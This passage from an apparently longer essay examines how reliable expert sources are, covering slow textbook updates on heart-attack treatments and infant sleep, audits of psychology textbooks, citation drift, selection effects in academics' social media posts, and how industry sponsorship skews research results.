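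Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, dispute the 1973 date. Someone who repeatedly tests accumulating data will eventually find a "significant" result by luck. With ten evenly spaced tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Boesen and Gluud therefore used a stricter threshold when there were few patients, and found that the evidence became conclusive only in 1985. They also doubt that the early trials should have been pooled, because some compared streptokinase with a placebo and others with heparin, another drug that acts on clotting, and many had serious risks of bias. Boesen and Gluud did not register their plan in advance, and they work at the unit that developed their statistical method, but their point about repeated testing is sound. If 1985 is the right starting date, the typical expert was only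 about a year late, though the slowest were much later. Antman and colleagues counted 14 reviews that still ignored the treatment or called it experimental after the pooled trials had shown about a 20% reduction in deaths at a far stricter level of significance.

Experts were also slow to drop a treatment that did not work. Doctors gave lidocaine to heart-attack patients to prevent ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. According to DeSilva (1981), doctors first accepted the practice because of a study with no control group, in which no patient treated for "warning" rhythms went on to fibrillate. DeSilva pooled six trials and concluded that the drug did prevent fibrillation. But a drug can prevent an abnormal rhythm without preventing death, and in 1989 another pooled analysis argued against routine use. American guidelines did the same in 1990.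 *Prophylactic lidocaine use in acute myocardial infarction* reports that use then declined, though American doctors still gave the drug more often than doctors elsewhere. A later pooled analysis of 18 trials found nearly the same death rate with lidocaine (3.6%) as without it (3.4%).

A textbook author who followed the latest pooled analysis in 1981 would have recommended lidocaine. In *Misleading meta-analysis*, Egger and Davey Smith (1995) gave a similar warning about magnesium injections, which had looked effective in pooled small trials but failed in a very large one. Some of the caution that Antman and colleagues recorded as delay would have protected patients in cases like these.

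Gilbert and colleagues read 83 books and pamphlets on infant care from 1940 to 2002, and found that some recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts as early as 1943 and as late as 1988. By 1970, two studies had compared babies who died suddenly with healthy babies from the same communities. Taken together, they showed that the odds of sudden death were about three times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. This estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47), and the comparison between front sleeping and all other positions did not become statistically significant until 1986. The evidence of harm in 1970 was arguably thin, but it should have been enough to stop recommending front sleeping, because the case for it rested on theories that nobody had tested. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a proper review in 1970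 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK alone.

### Audits of psychology textbooks

Several teams have checked introductory psychology textbooks for accuracy. Ferguson and colleagues looked at the 2012 editions of 24 leading American books, and Jarrett (2016) summarises their findings in *Introductory psychology textbooks accused of spreading myths and liberal-leaning bias*. At least half of the books gave a one-sided account of media violence and of stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when they fear confirming a stereotype about their group. A third were one-sided about spanking and the theory of multiple intelligences. Nearly half repeated the story that dozens of witnesses watched the murder of Kitty Genovese and did nothing. Accounts of the story also differ on the number of witnesses, which Jarrett gives as 33 and Dolan as 38.

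Nearly three quarters of the books did not challenge the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, but that does not mean they taught it. Ferguson and colleagues also chose topics where they expected problems, and admitted that the selection was not random, so their results cannot show how accurate the books are as a whole.

Warne, Astle and Hill checked what 29 psychology textbooks taught about intelligence against published summaries that had wide support among experts. According to Utah Valley University's *New UVU Research Examines Inaccuracies in Psychology Textbooks*, 23 of the books (79%) contained at least one inaccuracy. The most common, in nearly half the books, was a blanket statement that intelligence tests are biased against minorities. Another was the claim that scores predict nothing outside school, when they also predict job performance, income and health. Warne said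 the team had expected some mistakes, because no one can be an expert on every topic in psychology.

The number of books with inaccuracies depends on what counts as a mistake. The supplement to Warne, Astle and Hill's *What Do Undergraduates Learn About Human Intelligence* lists as inaccurate a sentence saying that most of the evidence points to "largely or entirely environmental" causes for racial differences in IQ. Many psychologists and geneticists would call that sentence correct. It also lists a remark that finding ways to measure intelligence has been challenging, and a passage that only raises the question of whether the tests measure intelligence or just what one culture calls intelligence. Each of these three is the only inaccuracy listed for its book, so without them the count would fall from 23 books to 20, or 69%, which is still high. The supplement reports the agreement between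 two coders for only five of the books.

Brown and Ferguson then tested whether the criticism had made any difference. Their paper, *Have Introductory Psychology Textbooks Gotten Better at Representing Psychological Science?*, compares 16 books from 2018 with 18 from 2023. To avoid relying only on their own opinions, they asked 393 psychology professors which subjects textbooks covered badly, and took 11 topics from the 34 replies. Two raters scored each book's coverage of each topic from 1 (absent) to 4 (completely unbiased). Dolan reports that coverage of video game violence and the Genovese murder improved, while coverage of corporal punishment and brain plasticity became more biased. More of the later books left out the troublesome topics. According to the abstract, which Stewart-Williams reprints in *Misinformation in Intro Psych Textbooks*, errors have remained common.

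The raters' standard is open to dispute here too. Brown said the study's biggest limitation was that its findings rest on the judgement of two psychology professors. Ferguson has also published research disputing the alarmist view of video games, so he was marking textbooks on a debate in which he had taken a side. His marks could still be right, but a researcher from the other side might have scored the same pages differently. The scoring also makes improvement hard to define, because deleting a false story makes a book more accurate but drops its score on that topic to the lowest possible value.

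*Failing Grade* examined 30 introductory psychology textbooks and found that 89% of those that defined or explained statistical significance did so incorrectly. A result is significant at the 5% level if data at least that extreme would turn up no more than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. People often misread this as meaning that the result has at most a 5% chance of being a fluke. But suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, and their studies detect 80% of the true ones. They will get 80 significant results from the true ideas and 45 from the false ones (5% of 900), so 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, will be flukes.

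### How citations drift

Textbook authors rely on reviews, and review writers must choose which papers to cite. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the citations behind one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein then damages the fibres. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them.

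Only ten of the papers at the centre of the dispute reported relevant measurements. Four supported the claim, all from the same laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten. Nobody had refuted the other six, but researchers rarely cited them. Two of the six came from the laboratory that produced the supportive papers, and one of these two was never cited again by the laboratory's own members, although they cited other data on the protein 104 times.

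Some citations also changed what a paper had reported. One team had found none of the protein or its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation of the claim. Other citations presented a guess as fact. Researchers had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited them when stating without qualification that the deposits come first.

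Reviews did much to spread the claim. Greenberg counted every chain of citations that supported it and found that 95% of the chains ran through four reviews by one research group, compared with 8% for four other papers chosen at random. The 95% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because each new paper extends every chain that the papers it cites belong to. From 1996 to 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold while the number of chains grew 777-fold. Still, a textbook author who read any of the four reviews would have seen the claim presented as settled and probably never learned of the contrary data. Greenberg studied only one claim, so the study shows how citation can make a weak claim look established, but not how often this happens. It also doesn't establish whether the claim is true.

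A 1995 medical journal article, quoted by Lusk in *Popeye was wrong. Or was he right?*, blames spinach's reputation for iron on a misplaced decimal point that made the figure ten times too high. The article cites a 1981 piece by Hamblin. The anthropologist Ole Bjørn Rekdal checked Hamblin's piece and found no evidence in it for the decimal error. *Academic urban legends about spinach and iron* quotes Rekdal's account of a more likely explanation from Sutton, that nineteenth-century chemists had contaminated samples or confused fresh spinach with dried. Mielewczik and Moll, in *Spinach in Blunderland*, write that the decimal story has appeared in numerous books and journals. Sceptics believed it too, including the writer who covered Rekdal's paper for The Scholarly Kitchen (2014). Each author who repeated the story was correcting a popular myth, and may have felt less need to check the correction.

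Researchers measure how often such mistakes happen by comparing a sample of citations with their sources. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 of these studies, covering about 32,000 citations in medical publications. They estimate that 16.9% of citations misreport their source in some way and that 8.0% do so seriously. One serious error is a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome whose cited sources never mention the syndrome. A minor one is "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The 16.9% also includes citations to papers that only cited the finding themselves, which some would not call an error.

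The individual studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find a total error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, an earlier review by the same researchers (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the rate at 25.4%. The lower rate in the newer review does not mean that authors have become more careful, because Baethge and Jergas got 17.0% when they recalculated the older figure with their new method, and they found no improvement since the 1980s. Articles in prestigious journals were only slightly more accurate.

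These rates are for journal articles, mostly reports of original research, and may differ for textbooks. But they illustrate how errors can accumulate along a chain of reports. If each link has an 8% chance of serious misreporting, independently of the others, a chain of three links has a 22% chance (1 − 0.92³) of at least one serious error. Not every such error leads to a false belief, because a claim can be true even when the paper cited for it does not support it.

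### What textbooks get right

The audits focused on contested topics, but most of a textbook covers other material. Textbooks are most dependable on old material that many people have tested, because false claims tend to get caught over time. Suppose that 10% of the claims in a new textbook are false, and that each false claim has a 20% chance per year of being exposed and dropped, while the true ones stay. After ten years, about 11% of the false claims will be left, and they will make up 1.2% of the surviving claims. If the chance of exposure is 1% per year, about 9% of the surviving claims will still be false after ten years.

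A claim's age is therefore weak evidence that it is true. The Gage and Genovese stories are old, but they describe single events that nobody can repeat, and they work just as well in a lecture if the details are wrong. A wrong definition of statistical significance can also survive for decades, because students who learn it rarely see it cause a problem. Parents could not learn from their own experience that front sleeping was dangerous for babies, because sudden infant death was rare even among babies who slept that way.

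Claims that people regularly use and measure are much safer to trust. Many chemists would soon notice an error in the boiling point of a common solvent. A nursing textbook's claim that amlodipine lowers blood pressure is similarly safe, because investigators have tested it in trials and clinics routinely measure the blood pressure of patients who take the drug. The same book's advice on which drug to try first would deserve less trust, because it depends on comparisons between drugs that newer trials can overturn before the next edition.

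## Which experts are seen on social media

Readers who do not want to wait for a textbook's next edition can follow experts on social media, where researchers often discuss new findings the day they come out. A textbook author at least tries to cover the field, but nobody is responsible for making a social media feed representative of expert opinion. What appears depends on which experts join the platform, which of them post, which posts other people share, which posts the software ranks highly, and which accounts the reader follows. An opinion that half the experts hold can be rare on a feed if those experts are less likely to get through these filters.

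### How an evenly split field can look united

Suppose 1,000 experts are evenly split on a yes-or-no question. Each expert who would answer "yes" has a 30% chance of posting about it, and each who would answer "no" has a 5% chance. About 150 experts will then post "yes" and 25 will post "no", so 86% of the experts who post will say "yes". A reader who follows all 175 will think the field has nearly reached a consensus. Following more people won't help, because this reader already follows every expert who posts.

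The trouble is not that most experts are silent. If both sides posted with probability 0.05, only about 50 experts would post, but they would still divide roughly evenly. The selection effect arises because the chance of posting depends on the opinion. In terms of odds:

odds among experts seen = odds in the field × ratio of the two sides' chances of being seen

In the example the ratio is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, so even odds become 6 to 1. Each further filter multiplies the odds. If "yes" experts are 1.5 times as likely as "no" experts to get through each of five filters, even odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. The feed will be 88% "yes", although no single filter is very lopsided.

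A reader who knew the ratio could divide by it to recover the true split, but readers usually have only a vague idea of it. Someone who sees 86% of the experts on the feed answer "yes", and knows only that the ratio is between 0.5 and 6, should conclude that between 50% and 92% of the field would answer "yes".

The probabilities in the example are invented. Measuring real ones would require asking the silent experts for their views, but most research on academics' social media looks only at posts.

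### Who joins, posts and gets noticed

*Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2025) covers the Twitter accounts of 97,737 US academics, about 14% of those who are research-active. The true share on the platform was higher because the matching method missed some accounts. Many people with accounts hardly use them. *Political expression of academics on Twitter* (Garg and Fetzer, 2025) covers 99,274 academics in 174 countries from 2016 to 2022. The most active 5% wrote 25% of the posts, while the least active half wrote 15%. Followers were even more concentrated, with 40% going to the top 5% of accounts and 10% to the bottom half.

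Some experts keep quiet on social media for reasons that could be related to their opinions. *Community and trust matter more than ever on social media* (Graham-Clare, 2026) reports a survey of over 10,000 researchers, almost half of whom said they hesitate to take part because they fear negative or hostile responses. If one answer to a question attracts more abuse than the other, experts who hold it will probably post less. Others post more than they would like to. In De Gruyter's *Where Next for Academic Social Media?*, over 60% of respondents said they feel pressure to maintain an online presence, especially those early in their careers. A few experts, including some doctors, post because companies pay them.

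Readers often see a scientist's post only because someone else shared it. Lasse Hjorth Madsen analysed 18,000 posts from 200 influential science accounts on Bluesky, a platform much like the old Twitter. His colleague Young reports that the posts with the most likes and reposts were mainly political commentary, mostly about left-of-centre US politics. The analysis was informal and covered only prominent accounts. But if the pattern holds more widely, people who find scientists through shared posts will see a higher proportion of political posts than the scientists typically write.

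The evidence on how platforms rank posts is weaker. Hansen and Estelle-Powers write in *From Hub to Hustle* (2026) that LinkedIn now gives company pages about 5% of the feed and personal profiles 65%, which would favour individual researchers over journals and learned societies. *Has Academic Twitter found its voice again?* (Times Higher Education, 2026) cites two people on visibility on X, formerly Twitter, but neither gives measurements. Communications consultant Andy Tattersall complains that X's algorithms were "choking content" in favour of misinformation, and media scholar Josh Shepperd adds that users can pay X for visibility but most academics don't.

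### Reach, standing and political views

Garg and Fetzer found almost no relationship between academics' citation counts and their follower counts. The correlation was 0.09, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the correlation between citations and likes was −0.02. These figures may understate the connection somewhat, because a few accounts with enormous counts can dominate a correlation and because citation rates differ between fields. Citations are also an imperfect sign of expertise. Even so, a reader comparing two academics can learn very little about their scholarly standing from the size of their audiences.

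Garg and Fetzer used an AI language model to label a sample of English posts on seven political topics as supportive, opposed or neutral. Of the posts on climate action, 29% were supportive, 2% opposed and 69% neutral. On immigration, 16% were supportive and 7% opposed. The seven topics together made up less than 4% of the academics' posts.

They then compared 7,724 US academics with 61,259 randomly sampled US users, scoring both groups on scales from −1 (opposed) to 1 (supportive). For climate action, the academics averaged 0.072 and the other users 0.008. For "cultural liberalism", which combines race, abortion and immigration, the academics averaged 0.055 and the other users 0.007. For "economic collectivism", which combines welfare, redistribution and taxes on the wealthy, the academics averaged 0.018 and the other users 0.001.

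These gaps don't show that academics hold more extreme views. The averages are all close to zero, apparently because silence counts as zero, so someone who often speaks up scores higher than an equally committed person who rarely does. Garg and Fetzer suggest that academics may just be more outspoken. The selection of users also makes a gap more likely, because academics had to have posted about politics near both the start and the end of the period, while other users only had to have posted something. Alabrese and colleagues found that when ordinary users did post about such issues, they were more likely than academics to take an extreme position.

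The US academics were milder in tone than other users. Software that estimates the probability that a post is toxic gave them an average of 0.049, against 0.085 for the others, and their language was slightly less emotional. Among academics in general, those with many followers and weak citation records wrote a little more emotionally, and more about themselves, than those with few followers and strong citation records. Their posts were also a little less toxic. The differences between these two groups of academics were all under a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to help anyone judge a particular account.

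Reach made more difference to what academics said about the climate. Those with many followers but no expertise in the subject averaged 0.068 in support for climate action, compared with 0.130 for experts with many followers and 0.158 for experts with few. Experts may have scored higher partly because they post about the climate more often. But a reader who gave most weight to the most popular academics would probably have underestimated how strongly the specialists supported action, whereas someone worried about left-wing academics on Twitter might expect an overestimate.

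### What political posts do to credibility

Alabrese and colleagues report that 44% of the US academics in their sample took a side at least once between 2016 and 2022 on abortion, climate action, immigration, redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of other US users. One post in seven years was enough to count, so people who posted often had more chances to be counted. Among academics, the share ranged from 38% in medicine to 65% in the social sciences. Academics were more neutral when posting about research than about anything else.

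The researchers then tested how people react to such posts. They showed each of 1,704 Americans five fictional scientists, randomly varying the scientists' gender, field, seniority and university. Each profile included a Twitter biography and a real tweet that together signalled the scientist's politics. Participants rated each scientist's credibility and said how willing they were to read an opinion piece by someone similar. The table shows average ratings compared with those for a politically neutral scientist.

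| Scientist's apparent politics | Credibility | Willingness to read |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | −11% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | −5% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −42% |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave nearly the same results. The much larger drop in credibility for strong Republicans is harder to interpret, because each political position came with only one biography and one tweet, and participants may have disliked what that tweet said. In a smaller experiment, 135 journalists saw biographies without tweets. They still rated the strong Republican 33% less credible than the neutral scientist and the strong Democrat only 5% less, but 62% of them were liberals.

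A scientist can lose credibility with readers without being any less accurate. The scientists in the experiment were fictional, so they had no track record to compare with the ratings. A political post should lower a reader's trust in a scientist's other claims only if scientists who write such posts are less reliable about those claims. The experiment did not test whether they are, and whether ideology changes research results is a separate question.

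The participants do not seem to have judged reliability very well. They rated a scientist whose field matched the subject of the tweet no more credible than one whose field did not. Democrats rated the strong Republican 60% less credible than the neutral scientist, while Republicans rated the same profile only 12% less credible, and these adjustments cannot both be right. *Science shouldn't be political* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Academic Ethics*, advises scientists to avoid political involvement in most cases to preserve public trust. That reason would apply even if politically involved scientists were just as accurate as neutral ones.

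These penalties may also affect who posts. Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a bigger loss of credibility than the experiment found, and many said they hesitated to share political views online. If scientists on the right expect a larger penalty for speaking up, more of them will keep quiet, and a feed will make the field look more left-wing than it is. Alabrese and colleagues did not measure this effect, but it could produce posting rates as unequal as those in the worked example.

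The reader's own choices can distort the feed further. Democrats were 69% less willing to read the strong Republican than the neutral scientist. Republicans were 30% less willing to read the strong Democrat, and 12% more willing to read the moderate Republican. Avoiding social media only partly helps, because journalists look for experts there too. Those in the experiment were 40% less willing to feature an article by the strong Republican.

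### The move away from X

*Elon Musk's Twitter takeover triggered academic exodus, study suggests* (Dolan, 2024) describes research by Bisbee and Munger on more than 15,700 accounts of academics in political science, economics, sociology and psychology. Activity had been declining since 2021, but it dropped sharply around 19 November 2022, when Musk, who had bought Twitter that October, restored Donald Trump's account. Academics with verified accounts, who tended to be more prominent, cut back on original posts more than others did. The timing suggests that Musk's decisions drove people away, though the study has no direct evidence of their reasons.

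Many academics who tried an alternative kept using Twitter. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (2024) followed academics who joined Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, early on. About half had given Twitter usernames that the researchers could trace, and about 80% of this group were still active on Twitter.

Bluesky attracted far more academics. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, matched 276,431 scholars on Twitter with a complete list of Bluesky accounts and found that 18% had joined by December 2024. Among those who had used Twitter that year, 27% had joined. Most kept their X accounts. By early 2025, 19% of the scholars who had joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts, compared with 12% of those who had not joined. Those who joined were also less likely to have gone quiet on X (18% against 31%),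 so much of the silence there came from scholars who had not moved to Bluesky.

Quelle and colleagues found that 31% of arts and humanities scholars on Twitter joined Bluesky, compared with 27% in the social sciences and 13% in medicine and health. If the fields with the highest and lowest rates had started with equal numbers on Twitter, about 70% of their members on Bluesky would come from the arts and humanities. Heavy Twitter users were more likely to join, as were people who had posted about political subjects such as affirmative action. How often scholars had been cited made little difference. The study did not record which side people took on political subjects, but it cites earlier work that found that Bluesky's users were largely left of centre.

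A scholar's chance of joining on a given day also roughly doubled just after a contact had joined, then returned to normal within a week. Scholars who already talked to each other would therefore tend to join around the same time, and a newcomer who follows one of them may soon be reading posts from the whole group.

More recent figures show academic discussion spreading across many platforms. Graham-Clare describes a 2025 survey in which use of X had fallen by 10 percentage points in a year. For work, 78% of researchers used ResearchGate, 62% used LinkedIn and 47% used WhatsApp, where outsiders cannot see what experts say in private groups. Hansen and Estelle-Powers report that 88% of scholarly organisations surveyed in 2023 were active on X, compared with 55% in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 57% of respondents thought social media did net harm by blurring evidence and opinion.

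Neither X nor Bluesky now gives a full view of research news. Arroyo-Machado, Robinson-Garcia and Torres-Salinas (2025), in *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump*, counted the users who mentioned 14,497 papers from seven journals. X had far more of these users overall between January 2024 and March 2025, but for papers published from November 2024 onwards the numbers were much closer, and Bluesky was ahead for two information science journals. Times Higher Education's *X’s dominance ‘over’ as Bluesky becomes new hub for research* (2025) reports that in March 2025, for the first time, Bluesky carried more posts than X about research published that year.

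Surveys of these changes can have selection effects of their own. PsyPost's *Scientists say X (formerly Twitter) has lost its professional edge* reports that about three quarters of the scientists and science educators in one survey found X "much less useful" than before for networking and science communication. Shiffman recruited the respondents through his own widely followed accounts and those of his contacts (*Leaving Twitter and Switching to Bluesky*, 2025). Scientists outside these circles, including any who had stopped using both X and Bluesky, would have been much less likely to see the invitation.

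Garg and Fetzer collected their Twitter data on academics just before the platform ended free access for researchers in 2023, so it misses most of the move to Bluesky. The academics who still post on X could have quite different views and tone from those in the study.

### Faster corrections and open criticism

Feeds can carry corrections long before books do. On 2 December 2010 the journal *Science* published a paper online reporting bacteria that could grow with arsenic in place of phosphorus. Two days later the microbiologist Rosemary Redfield posted a detailed criticism on her blog, and other scientists joined the argument there and on Twitter. *Science* printed formal criticisms six months later. Two groups published experiments that contradicted the claim in 2012, but the journal did not retract the paper until 2025. A student using a textbook written in early 2011 might have learned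 the claim without the objections that followers of the right microbiologists had seen within a week.

In *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers* (2022), Peng, Romero and Horvát compared 3,851 retracted papers with similar unretracted papers and found that Twitter posts tended to be more critical of the retracted ones. Critical posts can therefore be an early sign of trouble. But the retracted papers also received more attention after publication. People had mostly finished discussing the findings by the time journals retracted them, so many who saw the original claims on a feed may never have seen the retractions.

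Institutions that leave a hostile platform can miss criticism. In the summer of 2026, a row over plagiarism in British academia brought many scholars back to X, where they argued about how rigorously universities examine PhDs and whether their hiring is fair. Tattersall had found that more than half of UK universities were no longer active there. The podcast host Tanya De Grunwald told listeners that organisations which had left were missing criticism they needed to hear. Aine Mahon, who studies education, agreed that some of the debate had substance, but told Times Higher Education that X tends to produce defensiveness and "reputation management dressed up as debate".

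A criticism that readers can check for themselves is useful even on an unrepresentative feed. If a post shows that two images in a paper are copies of each other, it doesn't matter how many experts agree with the poster. But the same filters still affect which papers get this scrutiny. A paper that supports the opinions of the most active posters may attract fewer critics, so a lack of objections on a feed is only weak evidence that the paper is sound.

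## How money affects what sources say

A conflict of interest is a stake, such as a payment or a patent, that gives a source a reason to favour one answer. A company that sells a drug has one, and so does a doctor who accepts the company's fees. Without anyone saying anything false, the company can pay for research on the drug, decide what that research compares, withhold unfavourable results, pay the people who write the summaries, and pay people to post about the drug.

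### How true results can mislead

Suppose half the patients with an illness recover, with or without a new drug. The drug's maker runs 100 trials of 10 patients each. The chance that at least 7 of 10 patients recover is 176/1,024, so about 17 of the trials will have that result. If the company publishes only those, readers will see an average recovery rate of about 74%. Every published figure will be correct, but a reviewer who pools the trials will become more confident in the false conclusion that the drug works.

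A reader who knew how many trials the company had run could tell that the published results were misleading. If the drug raised the recovery rate to 70%, about 65 of the 100 trials would show 7 or more recoveries. Only 17 did, which is what you would expect from a useless drug, although 17 out of 26 would fit the 70% rate. Publication bias also occurs when nobody has money at stake, but a sponsor can choose which results to withhold.

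A company can mislead people using only other people's research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes how the American tobacco industry did this after studies linked smoking to cancer. In 1954 its research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable findings. Weatherall and colleagues call this tactic selective sharing and built a computer model to see how well it could work.

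The scientists in the model choose between two treatments. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, those who favour B test it, share their results with colleagues and update their confidence in B by Bayes' rule. Policy makers run no tests and start out doubting B. They hear from some of the scientists, and also from a propagandist who passes on every result that makes B look worse than A. Nobody invents or hides data. Under many of the settings tested, the scientists became nearly certain that B was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse.

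In one setting, 20 scientists each test a treatment on 10 patients per round. Treatment B's true success rate is 55%, and the only other rate considered possible is 45%. Each success therefore multiplies the odds that B is better by 55/45, and each failure divides them by 55/45, so only the surplus of successes or failures matters. A trial of B has a surplus of one success on average, but about 26% of trials have more failures than successes, by an average of three. If all 20 scientists test B, the propagandist will have about five of these trials to share each round, with a total surplus of about 16 failures. A policy maker who listens to 10 of the scientists will get a surplus of about 10 successes from them and 16 failures from the propagandist, and will lose confidence in the better treatment.

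This policy maker could do better by listening to at least 16 of the scientists. The propagandist often repeats results that the policy maker has already heard, so if the policy maker counted each trial only once, hearing from 9 scientists would be enough. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting from their simulations, the propagandist became weaker but could still mislead people. Larger trials also help. With 100 patients in each, only about 13% of trials would point the wrong way, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in a thousand would.

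In another version of the model, the propagandist runs trials and publishes only those that favour A. The propagandist does best by making the trials as small as possible, because small trials give misleading results more often. But sharing other people's results costs much less and is often more effective, especially in a large field that produces many small studies. Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result for each side. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than when the journalist reported two results chosen at random.

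The policy makers in the model never suspect that the propagandist is choosing what to show them. Someone who knew that a pamphlet contained only unfavourable results would give it little weight, so the model shows what selective sharing can do to people who take each result at face value. The model cannot establish whether selective sharing delayed public acceptance that smoking causes cancer, so the three philosophers rely on documents that historians obtained from lawsuits for that question.

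### Choosing the researchers and the questions

Companies can also influence a field by paying researchers who already use convenient methods. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, give the example of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which doctors hoped would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown at Harvard warned they might sometimes make the problem worse, and his group tested them by counting deaths. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks rather than years and cost far less.

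Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers whose views still suited the companies kept their funding, published a lot, and were invited to write textbooks and sit on government advisory panels. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

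Holman and Bruner point out that Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after working with industry. They argue that companies can bias research without corrupting anyone, by funding researchers whose methods already favour their products. They call this industrial selection and demonstrate it with a model of 20 researchers. The researchers choose between giving a drug, which works 45% of the time, and withholding it, which works 50% of the time. Each measures success slightly differently, and some of their methods make the drug look better than it is. A company funds the researchers whose methods favour the drug most. The money lets them run more trials, which influence their colleagues, and newcomers tend to learn their methods from the most productive researchers. Funding has no direct effect on anyone's beliefs or choices in the model, but even small amounts made the group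 less likely to conclude that withholding the drug works better.

In the model, adding public money could make matters worse. When a public agency funded the most productive researchers, much of its money went to people the company had already made productive. The group did much better when the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity. The model may exaggerate the danger, because its researchers never change their methods. Real cardiologists eventually ran a trial that counted deaths, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead it.

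Industry scientists often resent the suggestion that their work is suspect. Holman and Bruner quote three who call such distrust illogical, because scientists in industry, government and universities went to the same institutions and often trained in the same laboratories. This is a reasonable defence of their honesty, but industrial selection can bias a field even if everyone in it is honest.

A sponsor can also pay for sound research on a different question. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. The link was real, but evidence for it made it easier to blame something other than cigarettes. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls this tactic industrial distraction, and notes that companies often use it to shift blame from a product's design to its users.

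Industry money may also affect research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the journal's disclosure period. These ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, and scarce in research on how platforms' networks behave. The study cannot show that money caused the difference. Its definition of a tie is also broad, since it includes having worked with a company's employees. One author with a tie is enough to count the whole article, and only 21% of the individual authors had one.

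### How much sponsorship changes the results of trials

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), the largest summary of the evidence, covers 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Only four papers provided evidence on harms, and it was too imprecise to show clearly whether sponsored studies reported them differently.

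The sponsored studies were no worse by the usual standards. The reviewers found no difference in how well they randomised patients, for example, and sponsored studies more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who was receiving which treatment. Companies can afford to run trials carefully. A reader who judges a trial by a quality checklist may therefore miss the bias. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that no standard tool for assessing trials counted industry sponsorship as a risk of bias. However, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of other studies did. This warning sign is visible in the papers, so it helps to read the results before the conclusions.

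Companies might also get better results because they test better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) accounts for this by comparing trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

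Across all the pairs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. Oostrom counts some trials as sponsored because an author had a financial link to the manufacturer, but leaving those out made little difference. Companies tended to fund more effective drugs and to choose weaker competitors for comparison, so a simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials mixes the effect of sponsorship with the effects of those choices. Most of the evidence comes from antidepressants, and the effect was not statistically significant for antipsychotics alone.

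Most of the effect seems to come from withholding unfavorable results. Trials with different funders had similar doses, lengths and numbers of patients, and adjusting for such features hardly changed the estimate. But sponsored trials were much more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, while the result made less difference to whether other trials were published. Adding unpublished trials to the data reduced the effect. However, Oostrom could not see every unpublished trial and had to estimate the results of the missing ones from those that were available. Part of the effect could also come from unrecorded features of the trials, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients.

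More recent studies also find that results usually favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that they did so in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* covers 82 trials. Results favoured the drug in 81% of the trials where the funder owned the data and publication rights, and in 63% of the others. Oostrom compared the same treatments under different funders. Neither of these studies did, so the gaps may partly reflect differences between the drugs.

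The pattern also appears outside medicine. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes a study of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Seven of the 19 experiments with mixed or no industry funding found an unfavourable effect, but none of the 16 funded only by industry did. If the seven unfavourable results had been spread at random across the 35 experiments, there would have been a less than 1% chance of finding none among those 16.

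### Payments to textbook authors and reviewers

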